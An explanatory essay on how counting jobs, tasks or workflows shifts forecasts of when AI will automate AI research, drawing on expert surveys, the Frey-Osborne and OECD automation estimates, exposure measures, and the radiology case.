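# Jobs, tasks or workflows: how the unit of analysis changes forecasts of AI automating AI research

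## What are jobs, tasks and workflows in AI research, and what is being forecast?

AI research and development, or AI R&D, is the work of building and improving AI systems. Companies such as Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind employ researchers and engineers to do this work, and since about 2025 these employees have handed a growing part of it to AI systems. Forecasters try to predict when AI will take over the rest.

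Forecasts of AI automating AI research are hard to compare because they often predict different events. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) reported that Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, puts the chance that an AI model will fully train its own successor by the end of 2028 at more than 60%. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, tries to date a milestone it calls the Automated Coder, the point at which the leading AI company would rather lose its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. Economists more often estimate what share of an occupation's tasks AI could do. These forecasts differ in their unit of analysis, which is the thing a forecaster counts as automated. Clark's unit is a whole chain of work from start to finish, the Automated Coder's is a kind of employee, and the economists' is a single task.

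### How an AI company produces a better model

Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, an account of the company's use of AI, divides the work into engineering and research. Engineers write code, set up the computing infrastructure and oversee training. Researchers decide which experiments to run, interpret the results and pick the next idea. The same people often do both.

Owen (2024), in *Automation of AI R&D*, interviewed eight AI researchers and engineers about their working days. The tools have changed a great deal since then, but Chan, Padarath and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring AI R&D Automation*, use roughly the same list of steps as Owen. A researcher first chooses a question, such as whether changing a model's attention mechanism (the part that relates the words of a text to one another) would make training cheaper. The researcher then plans an experiment and prepares the code and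 data for it. The code rarely works at first, and one of Owen's interviewees expected about five rounds of debugging for a fairly complex training method. The experiment then runs on a cluster of specialised chips, where somebody has to book the machines, watch for faults and restart whatever fails. Another interviewee kept track of all this in a spreadsheet. Finally, the researcher interprets the results.

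The steps do not follow a neat order, because a bug or strange result starts a smaller cycle of guesses and experiments within the larger one and sometimes changes the original question.

Six of the eight interviewees stressed that planning and choosing hypotheses were extremely important, but their descriptions suggest that this work takes little dedicated time. All eight described engineering and debugging as time-consuming. The hours a step takes are therefore a poor guide to its importance, which is a problem for measuring automation in hours.

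Researchers also compete for computing power, or compute. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) cites an estimate that about 90% of the compute OpenAI spent on R&D in 2024 went to experiments, and only 10% to the final training runs of released models. Google makes its own chips, but its AI researchers were still waiting in line for them in May 2026, according to Bloomberg's *Google's Own AI Researchers Jockey for Access to Its Computing* (2026). Most researchers interviewed for Forethought's *Could Advanced AI Accelerate the Pace of AI Progress?* said that the time experiments take to run would hold back progress in a future with much more capable AI. Faster coding doesn't shorten that time, and it may well lengthen the queue for compute because more experiments will be ready to run.

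### Three units: job, task and workflow

A job is the whole role that one person fills. Anthropic's job advertisement *Research Engineer, Pre-training* shows how much one role can include. Pre-training is the first large stage of training, in which a model learns from a vast body of text. The engineer will design, run and analyse experiments, make the training infrastructure more efficient, build tools for colleagues and lead small projects. The sample projects range from preparing datasets to spreading a training run over thousands of chips. Anthropic would also like someone who will take on tasks outside the job description, so the listed duties do not fully define the role.

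A task is a piece of work with its own result, such as writing the code for one experiment. A task can be defined broadly or narrowly. O\*NET, the US government's database of about 1,000 occupations, lists the first task of computer research scientists as "analyze problems to develop solutions involving computer hardware and software", which could cover most of an AI engineer's work. Epoch AI's *Toward an O\*NET for AI R&D* (2026) proposes a list of more than sixty narrower tasks for AI companies.

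The share of tasks that AI has automated depends on how the work is divided into tasks. Suppose a list has four tasks (planning, coding, running and analysing) and AI does only the coding. AI has then automated 25% of the tasks. If the list instead splits coding into five smaller tasks, AI has automated five out of eight, or 63%, although it does the same work. METR (2026), a nonprofit that measures what AI systems can do, acknowledges in a note on productivity that economics has no standard way to divide working time into tasks.

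A workflow is the sequence of tasks that leads from a question to a finished result, including the handovers, checks and waiting along the way. In the attention example, the workflow starts with the idea and ends when the company decides whether to put the change into its next model. It includes planning the experiment, writing the code, having a colleague review the code, waiting for chips, running the experiment, analysing the results and probably repeating the experiment on a larger model. The workflow involves several people's jobs, and some of it, especially the waiting, isn't on anyone's list of tasks.

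The economic research that Owen reviews treats automation as happening to tasks rather than occupations, so a job can survive even if most of its content changes. A workflow can also stay slow when AI does nearly all of it, if the remaining step cannot keep up. This has already happened at Anthropic, where human code review became a bottleneck as staff began to produce more code with AI.

### Four outcomes that forecasts often blur

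Whichever unit they choose, forecasters may mean quite different things when they say that AI has automated it.

The weakest claim is that AI *can* do a task. Researchers usually establish this by testing the AI under controlled conditions. Cunningham and colleagues write that "automatability does not imply automation". A company may keep employing people for work that AI could do equally well at the same cost, because new tools spread slowly or regulation hinders their use. Chan and colleagues add that existing tests mainly cover software engineering and largely leave out choosing research ideas.

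Doing the task *in practice* is a further step for AI, and the evidence for it comes from company records. Anthropic reports that its model Claude wrote more than 80% of the code the company merged as of May 2026, up from a low single-digit percentage before February 2025. This is good evidence that AI is being used to write code, but weak evidence of anything more, such as higher productivity. The typical Anthropic engineer merged eight times as many lines of code a day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024, but Anthropic says this almost certainly overstates the true productivity gain.

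What an employer would like to know is whether a researcher *produces more*. Three measures compete here:

- Task speedup is how many times faster one kind of task gets with AI.
- Value uplift is how many times more valuable a person's total output becomes, once that person has changed what they work on.
- Researcher uplift is the factor by which AI raises a researcher's total effective output.

The speedup from AI can differ from the gain in value because people change what they work on when their tools change. When AI makes some work easier, they do more of it, including work that nobody would have bothered with before. METR's staff call these "Cadillac tasks". AI can save an enormous amount of time on such a task, compared with doing it by hand, even though the task has little value. METR (2026) therefore asked about speed and value separately in its survey of technical workers.

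Kwa (2026), a researcher at METR, distinguishes serial from parallel researcher uplift. A threefold serial uplift means AI is as useful as having every researcher work three times faster at everything, while a threefold parallel uplift means it is as useful as having three times as many researchers. The two differ when one piece of work has to wait for another. Kwa estimates serial uplift, and the simplest estimate, based on Anthropic's eightfold rise in code, is 2.83. This assumes that coding took half of researchers' time before AI, that the new code is as good as the old, and that AI helps with nothing else.

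The last claim is that *AI progress itself goes faster*. The research speedup is the factor by which AI raises the pace of progress, and it depends on compute as well as labour. Kwa calculates that if compute accounts for a little under half of what drives progress, a researcher uplift of 2.83 gives a research speedup of only about 1.77. That would explain why Anthropic could say in April 2026 that AI had fallen "well short of" doubling the pace of its progress while its engineers were producing several times as much code. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a review of the forecasting literature, also points out that if each new improvement is harder to find than the one before, more automation may be needed just to keep progress at its present rate.

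The forum post *A breakdown of AI capability levels focused on AI R&D labor acceleration* argues for measuring the acceleration of labour alone, rather than the research speedup, when the subject is misaligned AI. Its reason is that labour acceleration depends more on the AI and less on how many chips a company owns. The argument seems right for that purpose, but the measure leaves out too much for forecasting when future AI systems will arrive.

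The research speedup matters because it may compound, with better AI speeding up the research that produces still better AI. This is usually called recursive self-improvement, but METR (2026) found people using the term for any feedback, for feedback strong enough to make growth faster than exponential, and for AI development with no humans in it. Cunningham and colleagues therefore ask the narrower question of whether AI progress could keep accelerating with no growth in human labour, compute or other outside inputs. By their rough calculation, it could if each one-point rise on the Epoch Capabilities Index, a combined benchmark score, made AI R&D at least 15% more productive. They estimate that the figure has been about 9% since coding agents arrived, and think it has been rising. If the feedback did become strong enough, decades of progress could happen in years, according to the *International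 AI Safety Report 2026*, and governments would have to plan for that without knowing whether it was coming.

### One working week, counted in several ways

Suppose a researcher works 40 hours a week, spending 20 on coding and 20 on planning, meetings, watching runs and reading results. If an AI tool makes coding eight times faster but does not help with the rest, the 20 hours of coding shrink to 2.5. The same week's work then takes 22.5 hours instead of 40, so the researcher works about 1.8 times faster overall.

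| What a forecaster counts | Value in the example | Forecast it would feed |
|---|---|---|
| Jobs that AI has taken over | 0 of 1 | When AI will replace a researcher outright |
| Working time that AI affects | 50% | How much of research is exposed to AI |
| Speedup on coding | 8 times | When AI will no longer need human coders beside it |
| Speedup on the same week's work | about 1.8 times | How much more research the same staff can do |

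Every row in the table is true. A forecaster who counts jobs sees zero jobs automated both before and after the tool arrived, so there is no trend to extrapolate and full automation seems far off. The 50% figure measures exposure, which is the share of a job's tasks that AI could do or speed up, weighted here by hours. It would be the same whether the tool made coding twice as fast or eighty times as fast.

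The eightfold speedup suggests that the Automated Coder is much closer. One of the AI Futures Project's forecasters assumes that this milestone corresponds to a coding speedup of about 20 times, and that the speedup minus one doubles every five months. Starting from eight, it would take roughly seven months to reach 20. (This is an illustration, not anyone's actual forecast, as the forecaster's own starting point in mid-2026 was two.) But the speedup on the whole week's work can't pass 2, let alone reach 20, while the other 20 hours stay as they are, because the researcher would still have half a week's work to do even if coding took no time.

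The figure of 1.8 also rests on the assumption that the researcher wants the same mix of work as before. Cunningham (2025) shows that this is the lower bound, for work in which extra code is useless without more of everything else. If code can fully replace the other work, the gain is a factor of eight. Kwa's 2.83 lies between the two. It is what the week would be worth if the researcher still coded for 20 hours, produced eight times as much code, and the extra code partly made up for the lack of extra planning and analysis. The 1.8 is close to Kwa's 1.77 for the research speedup only by coincidence, since the 1.8 comes from hours saved and the 1.77 from an allowance for compute.

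Counting by workflow changes the result again. Suppose the week's work also includes a 40-hour wait for a training run, during which the project cannot progress. Going from question to result used to take 80 hours and now takes 62.5, a speedup of about 1.3 times.

In this invented week, the larger the unit, the less AI seems to have done. If real forecasts followed the same pattern, people who count jobs would give later dates than people who count tasks, and anyone comparing their forecasts could adjust for the difference. The first question is whether changing the unit does shift forecasts in a consistent direction. The second is whether jobs, tasks or workflows best track how much faster AI research actually goes.

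## Do experts give different dates for tasks and for jobs?

AI researchers expect machines to be able to do every task decades before they can do every job, which is odd because jobs consist of tasks. The evidence comes from surveys in 2016, 2022 and 2023, in which the research group AI Impacts asked some AI researchers about tasks and others about occupations. These surveys are the closest thing there is to an experiment on how the unit of analysis affects forecasts.

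*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, by Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, reports on a 2023 survey of 2,778 researchers who had published at a leading AI venue the year before. Their combined forecast gave a 50% chance that machines would be able to outperform humans at every task by 2047, while the date for every occupation was 2116. The dates for a 10% chance were much closer together, at 2027 for tasks and 2037 for occupations.

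### The two questions

The task question was about "high-level machine intelligence", which exists when "unaided machines can accomplish every task better and more cheaply than human workers". The job question was about "full automation of labor". An occupation counted as fully automatable once unaided machines could do it better and more cheaply than people, and labour counted as fully automated once this was true of every occupation. Respondents to both questions were told to ignore any advantage that comes simply from being human, such as being acceptable on a jury, and to "think feasibility, not adoption", so neither question was about when employers would replace workers.

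The two questions, read literally, should get nearly the same answer. If machines can do every task, and an occupation is either a bundle of tasks or one very large task, then machines can do every occupation. The date for jobs might even be slightly earlier, because the job question only required that suitable machines "could be built". Grace and colleagues call the gap between the answers surprising.

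In 2023 the task question received 1,714 usable answers and the job question 774. AI Impacts' *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023) explains that the group assigned phrasings at random to measure how much they affect the answers. For each question, half of the respondents gave the years by which they saw a 10%, 50% and 90% chance, and the other half gave probabilities for years the survey specified. The researchers then fitted a curve to each person's three answers and averaged the curves.

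| Survey | 10% chance, all tasks | 10% chance, all jobs | 50% chance, all tasks | 50% chance, all jobs | Gap at 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 2025 | 2036 | 2061 | 2138 | 77 years |
| 2022 | 2029 | 2050 | 2060 | 2164 | 104 years |
| 2023 | 2027 | 2037 | 2047 | 2116 | 69 years |

(Grace and colleagues also give the 2016 job date as 2136 in one place. The original report, *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017), put it 122 years away, which makes 2138.)

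Experts give a later date for jobs than for tasks in every survey, but the gap varies too much to convert one kind of forecast into the other. Most of the variation comes from the job dates, which moved 26 years later between the first two surveys and then 48 years earlier. The task dates moved by one year and then by 13.

### How solid is the gap?

*How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* (Adamczewski, 2024) also finds the gap in the individual answers from 2023. Among respondents who gave a number of years, the median answer for a 50% chance was 20 years for tasks and 70 for jobs. Among those who gave probabilities, the median chance within 20 years was 30% for tasks and 2% for jobs. So neither the curve-fitting nor the format of the answers created the gap.

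The year 2116 itself is much less reliable. Half of the respondents never gave a probability for any date more than 50 years ahead, so their probabilities for later dates come from fitted curves. Some of the others answered "never", which Grace and colleagues entered as 100 million years. Adamczewski recalculated the job forecast by their method and got 2843 as the date for an 80% chance.

The 10% dates are misleading in a different way, because they make the two groups' forecasts look closer than they were. Among respondents who named years, the median forecast put a 10% chance of full job automation 40 years away, compared with 5 years for tasks. The combined job forecast reaches 10% as early as 2037 only because a minority raised the average by giving high probabilities for early dates.

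Adamczewski also found that opinion on jobs was polarised. For the years 2080 and 2100, one large cluster of respondents put the chance of full job automation near zero and another put it near 100%. Answers about tasks never split this sharply. The two clusters may have disagreed about AI or understood the question differently.

### "AI researcher" as an occupation

Before answering the question about all occupations, the job group gave dates for four of them: truck driver, surgeon, retail salesperson and AI researcher. AI researcher came last, somewhere between 2047 and 2116 on the chart in Grace and colleagues' paper. That is later than the dates for "every task" and for any of the 39 individual tasks in the survey.

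Among respondents who named years, the average answer for AI researcher fell by about 22 years between 2022 and 2023 (after trimming extreme answers), while the answer for truck driver hardly changed. AI researcher was also the only one of the four occupations that respondents expected sooner in 2023 than in 2016. The question about AI researchers seems to have been hard, as about one in ten of those asked to name years skipped it, the highest skip rate in the survey.

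Three of the 39 tasks come from AI research, so the survey allows a rough comparison of all three units within the field:

- *Task.* Respondents gave at least a 50% chance that by 2028 AI could fine-tune an existing language model (train it further so that it scores better on some benchmark) from a one-sentence instruction.
- *Workflow.* Given a one-sentence research question, the AI would have to run a machine-learning study and write a paper good enough for a leading conference, with no further human input. Respondents put this after 2033 but before 2047. Replicating a published study fell in the same period.
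- *Job.* They expected the occupation of AI researcher to become automatable after 2047.

For AI research, the survey's respondents gave later dates for larger units of work, but the larger units were also harder. A hard task can get a later date than an easy job. Respondents expected AI to be able to do the whole job of a retail salesperson within ten years, sooner than they expected it to replicate one machine-learning paper.

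### Possible explanations

Grace and colleagues say that they do not know what causes the gap. It could be a pure framing effect, in which the two questions mean the same thing but prompt different answers. The survey shows that AI researchers are susceptible to such effects. Respondents who gave probabilities for set years put a 50% chance of machines mastering every task 34 years away, while those who named the years themselves put it 17 years away. Few respondents had firm views, as only 7.6% said they had thought "a great deal" about when such machines would arrive. Still, the gap between tasks and jobs is about four times as large as the difference between these two formats, so framing would have to be unusually powerful to explain all of it.

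Another question in the survey provides a rough check on the two dates. Respondents estimated how far their own area of AI had come towards human-level performance since they started working in it. If progress continued at the same rate, the median area would reach that level in 19 years, which is close to the 24 years in the task forecast and far from the 93 years in the job forecast. But an area such as speech recognition is more like a task than a job, so the check may be biased towards the task forecast.

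A second explanation is that people read "occupation" as including adoption or human preference, despite the instructions. The newsletter writer Zvi, in *AI Impacts Survey*, considers the possibility that respondents expected humans to bar AI from at least one job somewhere. The phrase "full automation of labor" does suggest a change in the economy rather than a laboratory result. The reminder to think only about feasibility also came early, with the definition of an automatable occupation, and is not repeated in the final question as AI Impacts prints it. This explanation would also fit the two clusters, if some respondents answered the question as written while others thought of jobs, such as judge or priest, in which nobody would want to replace the human.

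The answers about particular jobs count against this explanation, though. Respondents gave a very late date for AI researchers, even though AI companies have no obvious attachment to having humans in that job. The survey also asked the job group to name an occupation that would be among the last to become automatable. Computer and mathematical occupations were the most common answer, with 91 responses, followed by the sciences with 77. People seldom insist on having a human in these jobs. The jobs also involve little manual skill, so it's unlikely that respondents gave late dates for jobs mainly because they were thinking of robots.

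The order of the questions may also have mattered. By the time the job group reached the question about all occupations, they had answered questions about four occupations and thought of an especially difficult one. Somebody with a hard case fresh in mind will probably give a later date. But this can't fully explain the later dates for jobs, because in the order that Grace and colleagues describe, respondents dated the job of AI researcher before they had to think of a hard case. They may have been cautious about that job because they do it themselves and know its awkward parts.

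The task question also included the assumption that "human scientific activity continues without major negative disruption", which the job question lacked. Respondents who expected a war or some other catastrophe to interrupt research would therefore give a later date for jobs but not for tasks. In Adamczewski's recalculation, the job forecast reaches 20% in 2051, when the task forecast has already passed 50%. For disruption alone to explain that difference, respondents would have to see roughly a 60% chance or more of something delaying automation beyond 2051. Hardly anyone can have believed that, so the assumption probably explains little of the gap.

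Finally, respondents may think a job involves more than its tasks. If they took "task" to mean something narrow with clear instructions, a job also includes deciding what to do next, combining the pieces and noticing when the original question was wrong. The gap would then be partly real, because respondents were allowing for the work that joins tasks into a workflow. This fits the late date for AI researcher better than human preference does. But it can hardly justify a gap of 69 years, since the task question covered *every* task, and deciding what to do next is surely one of them.

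Random assignment makes it unlikely that the two groups simply held different views about AI, and a fluke is unlikely because three surveys found the same result. But the word "occupation", the earlier questions about particular jobs and the missing clause about science always appeared together, so the survey measures only their combined effect. To separate them, AI Impacts would have to vary one at a time, for example by asking some people the task question after they had given dates for the four occupations.

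Adamczewski treats the two questions as versions of the same question and pools the answers with equal weight, which gives a 50% date of 2073. The argument for pooling is that most people will remember only one date, and at present it is nearly always the earlier one, for tasks. Adamczewski checked 20 articles that cite the survey. Six reported only the task date, one reported both and none reported only the job date. The headline date in AI Impacts' *2022 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2022) also left out the job answers, with a warning that including them would make it later. Pooling is a fair remedy for selective quotation, but it is less useful for forecasting AI research because it hides the disagreement between the two questions and produces a date that answers neither.

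### Newer forecasts

All these dates record what AI researchers believed in October 2023, and they are now badly out of date. AI progressed faster than AI experts expected over the 18 months to October 2026, according to *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Todd, 2026). *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) reports that the AI Futures Project now expects AI that could replace a company's human researchers to arrive in 2027. AI Impacts ran another survey in 2024, but its *FAQ* still described the results as "coming soon" in October 2025, and the 2023 survey appears to be the latest with published results.

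More recent dates come from the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), which surveyed a standing panel in April and May 2026. The panel includes AI experts and superforecasters (people with an excellent record of predicting world events). The median expert expected AI to reach an 80% success rate by 2030 on software tasks that take a skilled person at least eight hours. The median superforecaster expected this by 2028.

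Another question was about artificial general intelligence, which the institute defined largely in terms of jobs. An AI system would have to outperform a 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation. The median date was 2050 among experts and 2047 among superforecasters.

The panel also put the job milestone later, by about twenty years, but the two questions differ in much more than their unit. The software question covers one field, while the job question covers law, medicine, management and every other kind of desk work. The software question requires success only four times out of five, which is a much lower standard than beating a top professional. The AI in the job question must also be on sale and cost no more than five times as much as human labour. Even the job question is partly about tasks, because the AI needs to beat professionals at only 90% of the useful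 non-physical tasks in each occupation, so it could pass and still leave all of them with some work to do.

For the job date, but not the software date, the institute also asked experts to assume that the milestone would arrive before 2100. The median expert gave that an 80% chance. Allowing for the other 20%, the chance of reaching the milestone is about 40% by 2050 and 60% by 2065, so the date with a 50% chance falls between those years, and the gap between the software and job dates is wider than twenty years. The panel's dates may all be too late, though, since its forecast for the end of 2026 had nearly come true before the survey closed.

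An older survey shows how much scope can change forecasts even when the unit stays the same. Gruetzemacher, Paradice and Lee (2019), in *Forecasting Transformative AI*, surveyed people at three AI conferences in 2018, using tasks as the unit throughout. The median respondent saw a 50% chance that AI could automate 90% of the tasks people are paid to do within 25 years, and 99% of them within 50 years. Raising the share of tasks from 90% to 99% thus doubled the forecast time. A difference of twenty years between the institute's two milestones could easily come from scope and difficulty alone.

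The choice of respondents can matter just as much. Sacher, Cotter and colleagues (2026), in *The AI expectations gap*, asked people how much of their own current work AI would be able to do by 2030. Over half of Anthropic's staff expected it to be at least 80%, compared with only 5% of US workers. Both groups estimated a share of their own work, but their jobs differ and Anthropic's staff see more of what AI can do. Expecting AI to be able to do at least 80% of one's current work is also not the same as predicting that it will take over the whole job.

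Respondents to the AI Impacts surveys expected automation much sooner when asked about tasks than when asked about jobs. But when economists switched from analyzing jobs to analyzing tasks, the estimated share of jobs at high risk of automation fell from 47% to 9%.

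## What happened when economists switched from jobs to tasks?

The estimates of 47% and 9% are both shares of jobs in the United States, and both are based on the same experts' judgements about what machines can do. The economists who arrived at 9% used those judgements differently, but did not think less of the technology.

### How Frey and Osborne got 47%

For *The Future of Employment* (2013), Frey and Osborne began with a workshop at Oxford University, where they and a group of machine-learning researchers read the O\*NET descriptions of 70 occupations. They asked whether state-of-the-art equipment could do the tasks of each job, given enough data. They gave an occupation a 1 only if they thought all of its tasks were automatable, and a 0 otherwise.

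To cover the other 632 occupations, Frey and Osborne picked nine O\*NET ratings, such as how much manual dexterity, originality or persuasion a job demands. The ratings represented three things machines did badly at the time: handling objects in messy surroundings, being creative and dealing with people. They fitted a statistical model to the ratings and the 70 labels, then used it to estimate the probability that each of the 702 occupations could be automated. They called a probability above 0.7 "high risk". Occupations in that group employed 47% of US workers, and those below 0.3 employed 33%.

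The unit is the whole job, even though the experts judged it by looking at tasks. If an occupation scores above 0.7, everyone who works in it counts as at high risk. Frey and Osborne thought these jobs might become automatable over "perhaps a decade or two", but they did not estimate how many would disappear.

Frey and Osborne gave computer and information research scientists, the closest occupation to AI researcher, a score of only 0.015, which put the job among the 70 safest, mainly because research demands originality. Applications developers scored 0.042 and computer programmers 0.48. Readers could not tell from a low score for the whole job that AI would take over most of the coding in it, as has now happened at Anthropic. Frey and Osborne did warn that their method did not count automation that only frees people for other tasks.

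### From 47% to 9%

Arntz, Gregory and Zierahn (2016) objected in *The Risk of Automation for Jobs in OECD Countries* that machines usually take over tasks, not occupations, and that people with the same job title often do different work. Using an international survey in which workers report what they do in their jobs, they matched the American respondents to Frey and Osborne's scores and estimated how the scores varied with the reported tasks. They then used this estimate to predict a score for each person's own job. Only 9% of US workers had a predicted score of at least 70%.

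Frey and Osborne gave bookkeeping clerks a 98% chance of being automatable, but only 24% of these clerks do their jobs with neither group work nor face-to-face contact. Scoring by occupation would give the same score to a clerk who reconciles accounts alone and one who spends half the day with clients, whereas scoring individual jobs would give them different scores.

The cut-off turns modest changes in the scores into a large change in the headline figure. Suppose half of all workers have a score of 0.9 and the other half 0.1, so that 50% are at high risk. If better information moves the scores to 0.65 and 0.35, the average is still 0.5 but nobody is at high risk. The scores in Arntz and colleagues' study moved away from both extremes in the same way. Coelli and Borland (2019), in *Behind the headline number*, show that Frey and Osborne's figure also depends on the cut-off, falling from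 64% with a cut-off of 0.5 to 48% with 0.7 and 31% with 0.9.

A later OECD study, using the same survey, gave 14% of jobs a probability of automation above 70% and another 32% a probability between 50% and 70%. With a cut-off of 70%, the share of jobs at high risk is 14%, compared with 48% on Frey and Osborne's scores. With a cut-off of 50%, the shares are 46% and 64%. The comparison is rough because the OECD averaged over many countries, but much of the disagreement seems to be about jobs near the cut-off.

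The switch to tasks also explains only part of the drop. In *Revisiting the Risk of Automation*, Arntz, Gregory and Zierahn-Weilage (2017) found that allowing for different tasks within occupations, with everything else equal, lowered the US figure from 38% to 9%. The other nine percentage points of the original drop must have another cause.

Osborne and Frey (2018), in *Automation and the future of work*, replied that the 47% figure was an estimate of the share of jobs that were technically automatable, not a prediction. They also noted that the 9% study used workers' sex, education and income to predict how automatable their jobs were. By that method, a woman with a PhD who drives a taxi is safer from self-driving cars than a man who has driven a taxi for decades. This criticism is fair, because whether a job can be automated doesn't depend on who holds it.

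They also doubted that work varies much within an occupation. Truck drivers and cashiers do much the same work everywhere, and where tasks do differ, companies can simplify them to suit the machine. Farm labourers in 1900 worked in different soils and weather, but nearly all of those in rich countries eventually got tractors.

One of Arntz and colleagues' examples supports Osborne and Frey on this point. Frey and Osborne gave retail salespeople a score of 92%, while Arntz and colleagues found that only 4% of them work without group work or face-to-face contact. If 96% of salespeople deal with other people, variation within the occupation can hardly explain why the two methods give different results for it. The two teams instead disagree about whether talking to customers prevents a machine from doing the job. Coelli and Borland also think variation within occupations explains little of the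 gap. They mostly blame the survey data, which have only 39 broad occupational groups.

Osborne and Frey's last argument is weaker. They say their model is better than the OECD's at predicting workshop labels held back for testing, but this only shows that it reproduces the experts' opinions, which may be wrong. For instance, the experts labelled accountants and auditors as fully automatable, although Coelli and Borland note that the job includes interviewing staff and interpreting how an organisation is doing.

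### Scoring tasks for language models

Arntz and colleagues inferred the importance of tasks from scores for whole occupations, without asking anyone to judge individual tasks. In *GPTs are GPTs* (2023), Eloundou, Manning, Mishkin and Rock used ratings of individual tasks instead. They counted a task as exposed if a large language model, or software built on one, would cut the time it takes by at least half. According to Epoch AI's review of automation research, people and GPT-4 both rated the tasks in O\*NET, and their ratings largely agreed.

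Alex Imas's newsletter post *How Will AI-driven Automation Actually Affect Jobs?* reports that about 80% of US workers could see at least 10% of their tasks affected, and about 19% could see at least half affected. A task counts as exposed even if a person still does it but twice as fast, so "80% exposed" does not mean that 80% of a job will vanish, as readers often assume.

Newer measures look at what people use AI for. *Indexing the Impact of AI within the O\*NET System* (Putka, Voss and Lewis, 2026) describes how researchers match millions of anonymised conversations with Microsoft's Copilot or Anthropic's Claude to O\*NET's tasks and activities. The results can differ greatly from the older ratings. *Measuring AI's Economic Reach* (Parshall and Lopez-Luzuriaga, 2026) cites Massenkoff and McCrory of Anthropic, who found that language models could in theory help with 94% of tasks in computer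 and mathematical occupations, while people were using Claude for only 33%. The true gap may be smaller, because Claude's records don't include what people do with other companies' products.

Parshall and Lopez-Luzuriaga suggest that earlier ratings mixed up three questions: whether AI can do the thinking, whether the task needs a body, and whether rules allow AI to help. They scored each separately and found that about 40% of US working time goes to tasks that pass all three. Professional standards, laws and the need for a morally responsible human block AI from another 20%. Physical and regulatory limits explain a good deal about nursing or plumbing, but little about computing. By their count, 84% of tasks in computer and mathematical occupations are purely digital and within AI's intellectual reach, and few of these jobs require a licence. Most of the gap between 94% and 33% must have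 other causes, such as people still learning to use the tools.

Their 40% also leaves out tasks that require specialist judgement or original discovery, which they treat as beyond AI's reach. That would exclude some of the most important parts of AI research.

### From tasks to occupations

An occupation's exposure score is usually a weighted average of its tasks' exposure scores. If the tasks have weights *w*₁, *w*₂ and so on, which add up to 1, and exposure scores *e*₁, *e*₂ and so on, each between 0 and 1, the occupation's exposure is *w*₁*e*₁ + *w*₂*e*₂ + … .

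Analyzing work by task requires a sensible list of tasks. One O\*NET entry is to "diagnose and repair heating systems", and AI may be good at the diagnosis but useless for the repair. Parshall and Lopez-Luzuriaga split such entries up before scoring them. O\*NET's entries for computer researchers are even broader.

A weighted average also assumes that tasks are separable, meaning that automating one doesn't affect how well people do the others. Imas thinks this is wrong for most jobs and describes an alternative by the economists Gans and Goldfarb. Their model multiplies together the qualities of all the tasks, so one botched task can ruin the whole product.

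Suppose a worker divides 40 hours equally among four tasks, and the quality of each task equals the hours spent on it. Output is the product of the four qualities, 10 × 10 × 10 × 10, or 10,000. If AI takes over one task and does it as well as the worker did, the worker can spend 13.3 hours on each of the other three, and output rises to about 23,700, or 2.4 times as much. If AI did its task at 42% of the worker's former quality, output would be about the same as before. At 10%, output would fall to less than a quarter of its original level. With equal weights, the exposure score is 25% in every case.

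Quality rarely rises in proportion to hours, so the real effect is smaller than these numbers imply. In the model, an employer gains most from automating the last human task, because it has to pay the worker until then. A worker could therefore become steadily more valuable until shortly before the job ends, and the number of jobs lost so far would give forecasters little warning.

### What the scores predicted

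Frey and Osborne's scores poorly predicted which occupations would shrink. According to ITIF's *Oops the Predicted 47 Percent of Job Loss From AI Didn't Happen* (2022), the number of insurance underwriters, who had the highest risk score, grew by 16.4% between 2013 and 2021, while the number of recreational therapists, who had the lowest, fell by 8.9%. Across all occupations, higher scores went with slightly weaker employment (a correlation of 0.26). ITIF is a think tank that had long criticised alarm about automation, but academic work has reached similar conclusions.

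Coelli and Borland ran a more careful test on the years 2013 to 2018. Employment in the high-risk occupations grew by about 7.4%, compared with 10.9% in the others, but the difference was not statistically significant. The exact probabilities predicted employment growth better than the high-risk label, and occupations with higher probabilities did grow more slowly. But this relationship largely disappeared once they accounted for whether a job was routine, a distinction economists had used for a decade before Frey and Osborne's study.

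*Rethinking Automation Risk* (Broady, Dunson and Barr, 2026) extended the comparison to 2019–24. Employment did worse in occupations with high or moderate scores from Frey and Osborne than in those with low scores, although wages rose in all three groups. In occupations where people could use Copilot for much of the work, employment and wages grew. The pandemic fell in the middle of this period and Copilot only appeared in 2023, so these figures are weak evidence of the effects of language models.

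The best evidence on language models comes from *The Labor Market Effects of Generative Artificial Intelligence and Job Loss Fears* (Hartley, Jolevski and colleagues, 2026), a survey of about 25,000 US workers between December 2024 and March 2026. Eloundou and colleagues' exposure scores strongly predicted which groups of occupations used AI at work, with some exceptions. For example, managers used it more than their scores suggested, and office staff used it less.

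Hartley and colleagues used the same kind of score and found no statistically significant change in job advertisements or layoffs in the more exposed occupations as AI spread. Their estimates leaned towards fewer vacancies and more people leaving work, but were precise enough to rule out large-scale displacement. They cite other studies that found losses among young and entry-level workers, so the overall result may hide some harm.

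Scores based on actual use may do better. Parshall and Lopez-Luzuriaga report that Massenkoff and McCrory's measure is related to the US government's projections of employment by occupation, while Eloundou and colleagues' measure on its own is not. But those projections are forecasts too, so this result doesn't test the measures against what happened to employment.

High exposure is thus a good reason to expect AI researchers to use AI heavily, but weak evidence that companies will employ fewer of them. It also doesn't indicate when either change would happen. As Epoch AI noted in its review, these methods only rank tasks or occupations, and surveys were the only approach it found that produced dates.

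### Radiology

In 2016 Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, said people should stop training radiologists because AI would be better than them within five years, or perhaps ten. He was right that AI would become good at reading scans. According to Imas, the US regulator has approved more than 870 AI tools for radiology, but they help radiologists rather than replace them. AI typically handles routine pattern recognition, which leaves radiologists more time for difficult cases, patients and clinical judgement.

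The mistake was to treat a forecast about one task as a forecast about the whole job. Frey and Osborne, who did not make this mistake, gave physicians and surgeons a score of 0.0042, one of the lowest on their list, though they did not score radiologists separately. In this case, assessing the whole job gave a better answer than assessing its most automatable task.

Radiologists' other tasks are only part of the explanation. If faster reading makes scans cheaper and doctors order more of them, hospitals may need just as many radiologists. Professional standards and laws also limit what AI may do without a doctor.

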